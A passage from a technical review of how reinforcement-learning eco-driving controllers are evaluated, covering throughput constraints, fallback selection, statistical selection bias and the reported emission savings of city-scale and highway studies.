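Here $f$ is the policy's emissions and $M$ is a number larger than any possible emission total. The search selects the policy with the lowest cost. If every learned policy breaks a constraint, the scenario uses the *fallback*, which is status quo driving. The status quo is also one of the options in the search, so it is selected when the learned policies meet the constraints but emit more.

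For example, suppose one candidate serves 990 vehicles with 205 kg of CO2, another serves 1,000 with 220 kg, and the status quo serves 1,000 with 250 kg. With $M$ set to a million kilograms, their costs are 1,000,000, 220 and 250, so the second candidate is selected because it has the lowest cost. If that candidate had served only 999 vehicles, the scenario would have kept the status quo, and the emission saving would have been zero.

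For each scenario, the selection formula searches the status quo and all 14 policies trained for the same share of controlled vehicles, not just the two trained for the scenario's own group. This makes it more likely to find a suitable policy, but also more likely to select a bad one because of random error.

The waiting-time check at the previous intersection includes cars that were due to enter the simulation but couldn't, so a policy can't pass by keeping cars off the road. The queue check is less strict than the formal constraint. The researchers looked for the largest increase in incoming traffic at which average queues stayed within 30% of lane length at 99% or more of the intersections, so up to 60 of the roughly 6,000 intersections could exceed that limit.

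The training reward has no term for any of the three network constraints, so policies get no signal during training when they fail a throughput check. This is not constrained-MDP training, because selection after training enforces the constraints.

Selection checks every scenario separately without the millions of multipliers that the methods in the previous section would need. It also tests the finished policy, so oscillation during training can't hide a failure. But it can only choose from policies that already exist. If training at the four-policy intersection had produced only holding and partial holding, selection would reject both and report no saving, even though smoothing could save 14%. Constrained training could supply better candidates for selection.

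*Multi-residual Mixture of Experts Learning for Cooperative Control in Multi-vehicle Systems* (Jayawardana, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds part of the choice into the policy. One network decides how much weight to give each of several existing driving rules in the current situation, and another adds a learned correction. GLOSA, for instance, works well in light traffic but less well in congestion, where the correction has to contribute more. In tests based on Atlanta, Dallas–Fort Worth and Salt Lake City, the method cut total emissions by a further 4 to 9% compared with the strongest alternative. A designer could include ordinary driving among the existing rules so that the policy could learn when to fall back on it. But the weights are learned by training on a reward, so the designer would still need to check throughput afterwards.

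### A score that assumes a fallback

Scoring a failed intersection as zero is right only if the cars there return to ordinary driving. Suppose a policy cuts emissions by 30% at half of a city's intersections and causes gridlock at the other half. If all intersections have the same emissions under the status quo, the policy scores 15%, slightly more than a smoothing policy that saves 14% everywhere. The first policy is the better choice if a working fallback restores ordinary driving at the failed intersections, but without one, half the city's intersections stay gridlocked.

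A deployed system would therefore need to store which policy to use at each intersection under each set of conditions. In the city-scale study, the choice can differ between peak and off-peak hours and between seasons. A real car would have to recognise the current scenario. If traffic doesn't match any simulated scenario, the safe choice is to drive normally, which lowers the saving below the simulated figure.

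### Why the score makes a poor training signal

The rule removes credit for holding, but by itself it doesn't teach a policy to stop holding. A designer could use the score as the training reward, but the rule treats a loss of one vehicle the same as a loss of a hundred. A policy that serves 900 of 1,000 vehicles scores zero, and it still scores zero if it improves to 950. Training compares the scores of different attempts, so when they all score zero, there is no gradient to show how the policy should change.

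Random variation in measured throughput provides a useful training signal only when the policy is already close to the throughput limit. Suppose the measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1%. Reducing the true throughput loss from 10% to 5% raises the chance of passing from practically zero to about one in 3.5 million, which is too small to affect training. Reducing it from 1% to 0.5% raises the chance from 16% to 31%, so the average score roughly doubles.

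The rule can also reward holding vehicles back early in training, when an untrained policy often emits more than ordinary driving. A policy that emits 5% more scores −5% if it serves every vehicle but zero if it fails to serve one, so it can raise its score by leaving a vehicle unserved. Setting negative scores to zero removes this incentive, but it also removes the information that would help a bad policy reduce its emissions.

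The designer can train with a penalty for each lost vehicle, using a multiplier that rises while the policy falls short, and keep the zeroing rule for evaluation. The penalty gives a useful signal at any distance from the limit. The designer can also collect the scenarios that used the fallback and train additional candidates on them. In the city-scale study, the training roads carried 200 to 400 vehicles an hour, so busier roads would be an obvious place to look for failures.

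### How random error affects the check

The city-scale study averages only five runs of each scenario, so a policy can pass or fail by chance. The *standard error* is the typical size of the random error in an average. If it is 1% for the measured difference in throughput, or 10 vehicles in 1,000, then with five runs the difference varies by about 2.2% from run to run.

Such variation is plausible in short simulations. A training episode in the city-scale study lasts 12.5 minutes. At 200 to 400 vehicles an hour, 42 to 83 vehicles arrive on an approach in that time. If an evaluation run is equally long, one vehicle crossing just before or just after the end changes the count by 1.2 to 2.4%.

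If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the true change in throughput, $\sigma$ is the standard error, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. A policy with no true loss has $\Delta = 0$ and passes half the time. A policy with a true loss of 1% passes 16% of the time, since $\Phi(-1) = 0.16$.

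More candidates make it likelier that at least one passes. For two independent candidates that each lose 1%, the chance is $1 - 0.84^2$, or 29%. The table extends this to the 14 learned policies in the selection formula:

| True change in throughput | One candidate passes | At least one of 2 passes | At least one of 14 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| −1% | 16% | 29% | 91% |
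| −2% | 2% | 4% | 28% |

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the candidates' errors aren't fully independent. All candidates share the same status quo baseline, so an unusually low baseline count helps every one of them. If half of the random variance comes from the baseline, the 29% falls to 25%. Exact ties also reduce the problem, because they count as passes. In light traffic, a sound policy and the status quo may both serve every car, and the sound policy then passes more than half the time.

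Random error can make a study's result too low or too high. Suppose smoothing is the only candidate and saves 14% at every intersection without losing a vehicle. If it fails the check by chance half the time, those savings are set to zero and the study reports a saving of 7%. But if two candidates each have a true throughput loss of 1% in 10,000 scenarios, about 2,900 of those scenarios will use a policy that breaks the constraint.

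The same simulations also overstate the throughput of policies that pass. A policy with a true loss of 1% passes only when its error is large and favourable, and its measured throughput is then on average 0.5% higher than the status quo. This *selection bias* arises because the same data are used to choose a policy and to evaluate it.

Jayawardana and colleagues say that the throughput improvement in their results is at least 0% "by design". A small average gain is therefore weak evidence that eco-driving helps traffic flow. With a standard error of 1%, a candidate that has no effect on throughput would show an average gain of 0.8% in the half of scenarios where it passes. The fallback contributes zero in the other half, so the overall apparent gain averages 0.4%.

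Choosing the candidate with the lowest estimated emissions introduces a similar bias. If two candidates have the same true emissions and each estimate has an independent standard error of 1%, the lower estimate is on average about 0.6% too low. With 14 such candidates, the lowest estimate is on average about 1.7% too low. *IntersectionZoo* may have a related problem, because it trained each algorithm with four random seeds and picked the best policy by its reward, throughput and emissions. Its reported scores are unbiased only if they come from simulations separate from those used to pick the policy.

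### Fresh simulations after selection

A researcher can remove selection bias by simulating the chosen policy and the status quo again with fresh random seeds, the numbers that determine the simulator's random events, and reporting throughput and emissions only from these new runs. A policy with a true throughput loss of 1% will then show a 1% loss on average, even if it showed a 0.5% gain during selection.

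The fresh runs add relatively little simulation when there are many candidates. Simulating 14 policies and the status quo five times each takes 75 runs per scenario. Five fresh runs each of the selected policy and the status quo add 10 more, or 13%. With only two candidates, selection takes 15 runs, so the same 10 extra runs add two thirds.

The researcher has to report the new results as they are, even when they are disappointing. If the researcher switches to the fallback wherever the fresh runs show a loss, those runs become part of the selection, and an unbiased report needs a third set. Using the fresh runs as a second check catches more bad policies. With two candidates that each lose 1%, the chance of keeping a harmful policy falls from 29% to about 5%. But with two candidates that lose nothing, the chance of keeping one falls from 75% to 38%, so the researcher gives up many real savings.

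### A stated margin

More simulation doesn't fix the high rejection rate of sound policies. Without ties, a policy whose true throughput equals the status quo will measure slightly below it half the time, whether the researcher runs 5 simulations or 5,000. The requirement needs some tolerance. Medical trials use a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss that the investigators will accept when they compare a new treatment with an existing one. For throughput, the designer chooses a margin $m$ and accepts a policy if

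$$\hat\Delta - 1.645\,\sigma > -m,$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the measured change in throughput. The factor 1.645 limits the chance of accepting a policy whose true loss equals the margin to 5%. The next table assumes a standard error of 1% with five runs, which shrinks as the number of runs grows:

| Requirement | Runs per policy | Passes with no true loss | Passes with 1% loss | Passes with 2% loss |
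|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measured loss | 5 | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| No measured loss | 43 | 50% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Margin of 1% | 5 | 26% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Margin of 1% | 43 | 90% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Margin of 2% | 5 | 64% | 26% | 5% |
| Margin of 2% | 11 | 91% | 44% | 5% |

With five runs, a margin of 1% rejects even more sound policies than the original rule, because passing the test requires strong evidence that the loss is small. Accepting 90% of sound policies at this margin requires 43 runs. A margin of 2% requires only 11 runs for about the same acceptance rate, but it also accepts 44% of policies with a true loss of 1%.

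The margin also lets queues grow. At the four-policy intersection, a 1% margin allows a controller to leave 10 vehicles an hour unserved. Over a four-hour peak, that would leave 40 vehicles waiting, a queue of about 300 m in a single lane. Holding saves 0.44 kg of CO2 per unserved vehicle there, so the margin allows a saving of 4.4 kg an hour, or 1.8% of status quo emissions. A reported saving of 2% could then come almost entirely from holding. The designer should therefore set the margin before seeing any results and publish it with the emission saving it could produce.

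Testing every candidate against a margin would again raise the chance that one passes by luck. If 14 independent candidates each have a true loss of 1%, at least one passes the 1% margin 51% of the time. A better method is to choose one candidate in the first set of runs, using a loose throughput limit, and then test only that candidate against the margin with fresh seeds. If its true loss is 1%, its chance of passing stays at 5%.

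Testing the chosen policy and the status quo with 43 fresh runs each adds 86 runs per scenario to the original 75, or 86 million simulations for a million scenarios. Running this second test on only 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios takes 86,000 simulations. It can't correct the choices in the remaining scenarios, but it can estimate how many of them use a policy that lowers throughput.

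## Judging the reported emission savings

Jayawardana and colleagues report that eco-driving would cut CO2 at signalised intersections by 11 to 22% if every vehicle took part. They say their city-scale study is nearly four orders of magnitude larger than any before it. The study imposes a throughput constraint in every scenario. The reliability of this estimate depends on what happened where policies failed that constraint, and on several assumptions about signals, drivers and demand.

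### Results in three cities

The study covers Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco. The paper reports both 6,011 and 6,110 intersections; the city counts in its appendix add up to 6,110. The table shows peak-hour savings, and off-peak savings are within two percentage points of these.

| Share of vehicles eco-driving | Atlanta | Los Angeles | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
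| 20% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 14.5% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 21.2% | 15.0% | 10.9% |

The first eco-driving cars save the most, because each one also changes how the conventional cars behind it drive. Jayawardana and colleagues say that 10% adoption achieves 25 to 50% of the full benefit. The figures in the table are 26% for Atlanta, 31% for Los Angeles and 59% for San Francisco, so the range is somewhat wider than stated.

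Long approaches and high speed limits give a car more room to adjust its speed, which probably explains why Atlanta does best. At full adoption, the correlation between lane length and saving is 0.47 in Atlanta, 0.46 in Los Angeles and 0.28 in San Francisco. Savings tend to be slightly smaller in heavier traffic (correlations between −0.10 and −0.17).

About 70% of the benefit comes from 20% of the intersections. A city could therefore start by equipping a fifth of its intersections to send signal timings to cars. But the best fifth at 10% adoption overlaps little with the best fifth at full adoption, so early installations might be in the wrong places.

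The fallback to ordinary driving may produce some of this concentration. Suppose every intersection could save the same amount, but only 29% passed the throughput, queue and waiting-time checks. The top 20% would then supply 20/29, or 69%, of the total savings. Jayawardana and colleagues list failed checks as one of three reasons for low savings, along with unsuitable roads and poorly trained policies, but they don't say how many intersections each reason applies to.

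The million scenarios also contain only about 49,000 different traffic situations in which to test throughput. These combine 6,110 intersections, two times of day (peak and off-peak) and four levels of eco-driving share. Season and weather enter the simulation only as temperature and humidity, which change a car's emissions but not how people drive or how many cars arrive. The scenarios with electric and hybrid cars likewise use the same roads and traffic volumes.

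Each traffic situation appears in about 20 scenarios with five runs each, or roughly 100 runs in total. If those runs used different random seeds, pooling their vehicle counts would provide more than the 43 runs needed for a 1% throughput margin in the previous section's example.

### A throughput gain that can't be negative

The paper reports that eco-driving leaves throughput unchanged or raises it. But the selection step replaces any policy that lowers throughput, so this result does not show how the policies would perform without that step.

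Suppose one set of policies raises throughput by 1% at every intersection. A second set raises it by 2% at half of them and lowers it by 10% at the other half, for an average loss of 4%. After the fallback, both sets show an average gain of 1%.

The share of scenarios that used the fallback would distinguish the two sets, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports it. Readers can't infer the share from the emission figures, because San Francisco's 11% saving could mean 11% at every intersection, or 22% at half of them and ordinary driving at the other half.

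Jayawardana and colleagues probably have the missing numbers already, since they had to simulate the candidate policies in order to reject some.

### Is it a lower bound?

The paper calls its savings a lower bound on what eco-driving could achieve. This is reasonable within the simulation, because the strict limits at each intersection and the optimised signals (with green times from 15 to 45 seconds in steps of five) both reduce the savings, and better-trained policies could replace some of the fallbacks.

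The simulated roads are also busier than they should be based on the data. Jayawardana and colleagues assign 8.4% of a day's traffic to each of eight peak hours and 5.5% to each of eleven off-peak hours. These shares add up to 128% of the day's traffic, even without the remaining five hours of the night. Savings tend to fall when traffic is heavier, so this error probably makes the percentage savings slightly too low.

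The savings could be smaller on real roads, where several of the simulation's assumptions may not hold. The policy receives the time until the next green and the greens after it, which is easy to supply when the signal follows a fixed plan, but many real signals change their timing in response to traffic. The paper's appendix cites work by Mahler and Vahidi in which knowledge of signal timing raised fuel economy by 61% in a favourable example with fixed-time signals, by 16% across 1,000 simulations with several signals, and by 6% with signals that respond to traffic.

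The simulated drivers are based on recordings from one signalised intersection in Florida. Drivers in Los Angeles may leave different gaps or accelerate harder, and people may react to a slow car in front in ways the recordings don't show. Jayawardana and colleagues accept that this needs research on human behaviour. They cite a simulation by Yang, Rakha and Ala in which eco-driving increased fuel use when few cars took part, because the other drivers changed lanes so often.

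The most important assumption for throughput is that each intersection is isolated. Each simulated intersection has artificial neighbours, where everyone drives normally. At full adoption, cars at the real neighbours would be eco-driving too, and the slow approaches at one intersection could interact with those at another. In the two-signal corridor that Jiang and colleagues simulated, this interaction cut throughput by one car in eight when the signals were 320 m apart. The appendix of the city-scale study also cites a 2017 network simulation by Garcia-Castro and colleagues, in which more eco-drivers lowered emissions in light and medium traffic but raised them in heavy traffic.

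The 11 to 22% is therefore a lower bound for the simulated intersections under the study's assumptions, but savings on the three cities' actual streets could be smaller.

### Induced travel

Induced travel is the extra driving people do because driving has become cheaper or quicker. The city-scale study includes official travel forecasts up to 2050, but not travel induced by eco-driving.

Suppose eco-driving cuts emissions per trip by 15% and the number of trips then rises by 3%. Total emissions are 0.85 × 1.03 = 0.876 of what they were, so the saving shrinks to 12.4%. In general, a saving of $s$ disappears when traffic grows by

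$$\frac{s}{1-s},$$

which is 12% for a saving of 11%, and 28% for a saving of 22%. Growth that large seems unlikely from smoother driving alone. On a busy road, however, extra cars also lengthen the queues for everyone else, so less growth would be enough.

A throughput constraint can't account for induced travel, because it compares the controller and the status quo on the same list of scheduled vehicles. Induced travel could even be greater under a controller that does well on throughput, since people travel more when trips take less time. Estimating it requires a model of how people choose whether and when to travel.

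### From intersections to national emissions

Jayawardana and colleagues estimate that eco-driving would save 1.34% to 2.68% of US emissions. They multiply transport's share of US emissions (29%) by the share of transport emissions from land transport (81%), the share of driving that takes place around intersections (51.9%) and the eco-driving saving (11% to 22%). They compare the lower estimate to Israel's national emissions and the higher one to Nigeria's.

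The 51.9% share is the weakest part of the estimate because it counts all miles driven on arterial and collector roads, including minor rural ones, as driving at signalised intersections. Counting only urban roads lowers the share to 35% and the national saving to between 0.9 and 1.8%, but still includes miles driven far from any traffic light.

The estimate that intersections waste up to 14.6% of land transport's CO2 also can't serve as independent evidence that large savings exist. It comes from multiplying the 51.9% by 28%, the average saving in 21 earlier eco-driving studies plus one standard deviation.

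### One intersection and a quarter less CO2

In 2022, Jayawardana and Wu found a 25% cut in CO2 at a single intersection, which is higher than the city-scale results, but fuel use fell by only 18%. The CO2 and fuel reductions differ because the emission model assigns no emissions to a car that is slowing down. They expect the two reductions to be about the same under a better model.

Under ordinary driving, each simulated car used 0.116 litres of petrol, which should release, as roughly estimated, about 270 g of CO2, but the emission model recorded 131 g. The 18% figure is therefore the better one to compare with the city-scale study, and it falls within that study's range.

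The saving also depends on how the baseline cars are driven. Jayawardana and Wu compared the same learned policy with three simulated populations of drivers and with Eco-CACC, a hand-designed controller that plans each car's speed by predicting how the queue will clear.

| Learned policy compared with | Fuel | CO2 | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical drivers | −17.8% | −25.4% | +19.9% |
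| Drivers with random variation | −18.4% | −27.4% | +20.6% |
| A mix of cautious and aggressive drivers | −25.5% | −33.4% | +31.9% |
| Eco-CACC | −4.7% | −3.0% | −1.0% |

Replacing identical drivers with a mixed population raises the CO2 saving from 25% to 33% without changing the policy. In the last row, Eco-CACC used 13.7% less fuel than the identical drivers and was slightly faster than the learned policy, which suggests that most of the benefit doesn't require learning.

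Holding cars back is unlikely to explain these savings, because average speed rose and one more car crossed in each green phase. But the traffic level favoured the learned policy. If both directions get equal green time, the signal cycle lasts 68 seconds, and at 800 vehicles an hour about 15.1 cars arrive in each cycle. The learned policy got 15 through. Ordinary drivers got one fewer through, so their queue would grow by about one car every cycle, and their average speed would drop further the longer the simulation ran. At 600 vehicles an hour, only 11.3 cars would arrive per cycle and all of them could get through in either case, so the speed advantage would probably be smaller.

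### Smaller savings on larger networks

Jayawardana and colleagues mainly compare their result with a 2020 review by Mintsis and colleagues, which found benefits between 2 and 56%. The average over 21 studies was 17%, with a standard deviation of 11%. The city-scale result is close to that average, but this only weakly confirms it, because most of the earlier studies covered one or two intersections, or a few along a route, under simplified traffic.

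Savings often shrink when the same idea is applied to a larger network. In a simulation by Tielert and colleagues, cited in the appendix, messages from traffic lights to cars saved up to 22% for one vehicle at one intersection, but 8% for many vehicles in a road network. In *IntersectionZoo*, the speed-advice rule GLOSA kept a benefit of at most 2.3% after zeroing.

GLOSA is a simpler rule than Eco-CACC and guided only a third of the vehicles, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, a designer shouldn't expect speed advice to save anywhere near as much across a city as the 14% reported at one busy intersection.

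### Highway traffic with travel time held fixed

Road trials of traffic smoothing have mostly taken place on highways, where the waste comes from *stop-and-go waves*. One driver brakes, the next brakes harder, and the disturbance travels backwards through the traffic. A controlled car can absorb a wave by slowing early and letting a gap open in front of it. This looks much like holding, so it matters most whether the car later makes up the distance it lost.

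Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, answer it by construction. They used nine weeks of camera data from Interstate 24 near Nashville to reconstruct over 500,000 car journeys through morning traffic. For each one, they calculated a smoother journey with the same start, end and duration. If $x^{\text{ref}}_k$ is the original car's position at second $k$, the smoothed car's position $x_k$ has to satisfy

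$$x^{\text{ref}}_k - \delta \;\le\; x_k \;\le\; x^{\text{ref}}_k.$$

The smoothed car can never get ahead of the original, because that would mean driving through the traffic in front, or fall more than a distance $\delta$ behind it. Both cars reach the end of the road at the same moment, so none of the emission saving can come from delayed or missing vehicles.

With the limit $\delta$ at 0.1 miles, CO2 from passenger cars fell by 9.8 to 14.1%, depending on the lane. With a limit of 0.02 miles, or about 32 m, it still fell by 6 to 11%. The saving was smallest, at 2.5%, on a day when an incident closed several lanes, because the smoothed cars had too little room to avoid long slowdowns.

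These figures show that a substantial saving is available without any loss of travel time, but not that a controller could achieve it. The calculation relies on knowing the whole journey in advance, and it compares each car only with its own original path, so a smoothed car might run into the smoothed car ahead. It also leaves out drivers who cut into the gap ahead of a car. Ji and colleagues note that both cut-ins and tailgating occurred in field experiments, and that none of the eight earlier results in their comparison came with a limit on the gap.

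### The Interstate 24 test

In November 2022, a group of universities and companies drove 100 partly automated cars on the same highway in rush hour. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls this the largest field test of using automated vehicles to smooth traffic. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, a central program sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network, and a controller in each car adjusted its cruise control. Some of these controllers were trained with reinforcement learning.

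*CIRCLES*, Vanderbilt University's summary of the project, states that the controlled cars made up about 5% of traffic and reduced fuel use for all vehicles. The project's final report to the US Department of Energy, also titled *CIRCLES*, puts their local share at "upwards of 2%". The difference matters for scaling up the result, since 100 cars are 5% of 2,000 vehicles but 2% of 5,000.

Ji and colleagues list a 12 to 16% reduction in CO2 in the field for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers in the same line of work had earlier found a 35% reduction in simulations using recorded Interstate 24 traffic. The conditions weren't identical, but a drop of more than half is a good reason to discount results from simulation alone.

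CIRCLES's *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* lists two objectives for the test, saving fuel by smoothing waves and increasing throughput at bottlenecks. Yet the project's summaries give no vehicle count, and neither do the abstracts of its overview articles, including *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*. Without a count from the detailed results, the fuel saving can't be treated as a saving at equal throughput. Such a count should be possible, because the cameras along the highway cover every lane.

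### Other trials on real roads

A smaller trial took place at Mcity, a test track for automated vehicles in Michigan. *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) compares an automated Audi A3 with the same model driven by a human, on a route with an on-ramp, a speed reduction zone and a roundabout. The controller, which calculates its speeds rather than learning them, raised fuel economy by 20% and cut average travel time by 17%, from 218 seconds.

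A 20% gain in miles per gallon is a 16.7% cut in fuel per mile, so the two kinds of percentage should be converted to the same measure before they are compared. The car's travel time also fell, so it didn't save fuel by travelling more slowly. But the results cover only one car, so they can't show how many others got through.

A trial of new signal timings has a different problem, because a city can't run the old and new timings on the same street at the same time. Suppose an intersection serves 1,000 vehicles an hour with 250 kg of CO2 before retiming, and 950 vehicles with 230 kg afterwards. Total emissions fall by 8% and emissions per vehicle by 3%. The vehicle count may have dropped because schools were closed and fewer people drove, or because 50 vehicles were stuck in a queue that extended beyond the detectors.

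Distinguishing these cases requires counting arrivals upstream of the longest queue. Alternating the old and new timings from day to day over several weeks would keep a holiday or a spell of bad weather from affecting only one of them.

### The missing comparison

None of these results shows how much of an emission saving depends on how the designer protects throughput. Jayawardana and colleagues report only policies that were selected, and Jayawardana and Wu tested only one reward. Measuring this dependence would require training the same controller in three ways that differ in how they protect throughput.

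The first version would minimise emissions alone. The second would add a fixed penalty, with a weight tuned on intersections left out of the final test. The third would use a Lagrange multiplier. All three would have the same neural network, training scenarios and number of training steps, and the researchers would train each with at least five random seeds.

The researchers would score every version twice, before and after zeroing. Invented results might look like this:

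| Training | CO2 before zeroing | Throughput before zeroing | CO2 after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions only | −25% | −6% | −4% |
| Fixed penalty | −17% | −1.5% | −9% |
| Lagrange multiplier | −14% | −0.2% | −11% |

In this example, the controller with the largest saving before zeroing has the smallest afterwards, because most of its saving comes from intersections where it lets fewer vehicles through. The penalty helps, but a weight tuned elsewhere is too low at some intersections. If the real results showed similar savings after zeroing in all three rows, selecting policies after training would be enough, and constrained training would not be worth the extra effort.

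The test scenarios should include traffic close to saturation and neighbouring intersections where cars also eco-drive, because these cases have the least existing evidence. Each run should continue until the road is empty, with throughput recorded after a fixed hour. Testing the fifteen trained policies and the status quo on 1,000 scenarios, with five runs of each policy per scenario, would take 80,000 simulations, a small fraction of what the selection step needs for a million scenarios.

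### A checklist for a claimed saving

| What to ask | What should raise doubt |
|---|---|
| What did the researchers divide emissions by? | Vehicles served, kilometres or seconds, with no total for a fixed list of scheduled vehicles |
| How did throughput change before zeroing or fallback? | Only a figure that can't be negative, or no count at all |
| How often did the policy fail the check? | No failure rate, or an average over intersections that hides the worst ones |
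| What happened to vehicles still waiting at the end? | Averages over finished trips only |
| Did trips take longer, on any approach? | Waiting time as the only measure of delay |
| Who drives and who sets the signals in the baseline? | Uncalibrated drivers, poor signal timing, or a baseline whose queue keeps growing |
| How busy was the road? | Light traffic only, or a single demand level chosen near saturation |
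| What did the neighbouring intersections do? | No neighbours, or neighbours without any controlled cars |
| What share of vehicles took part? | A headline for 100% adoption applied to the next few years |
| Do the final figures come from fresh runs? | The same simulations used to choose the policy and to report its saving |
| For a road trial, what was the comparison? | Different weeks with no count of arriving vehicles |
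| Does the claim extend to a city or country? | No allowance for induced travel, or a multiplier that treats most driving as intersection driving |
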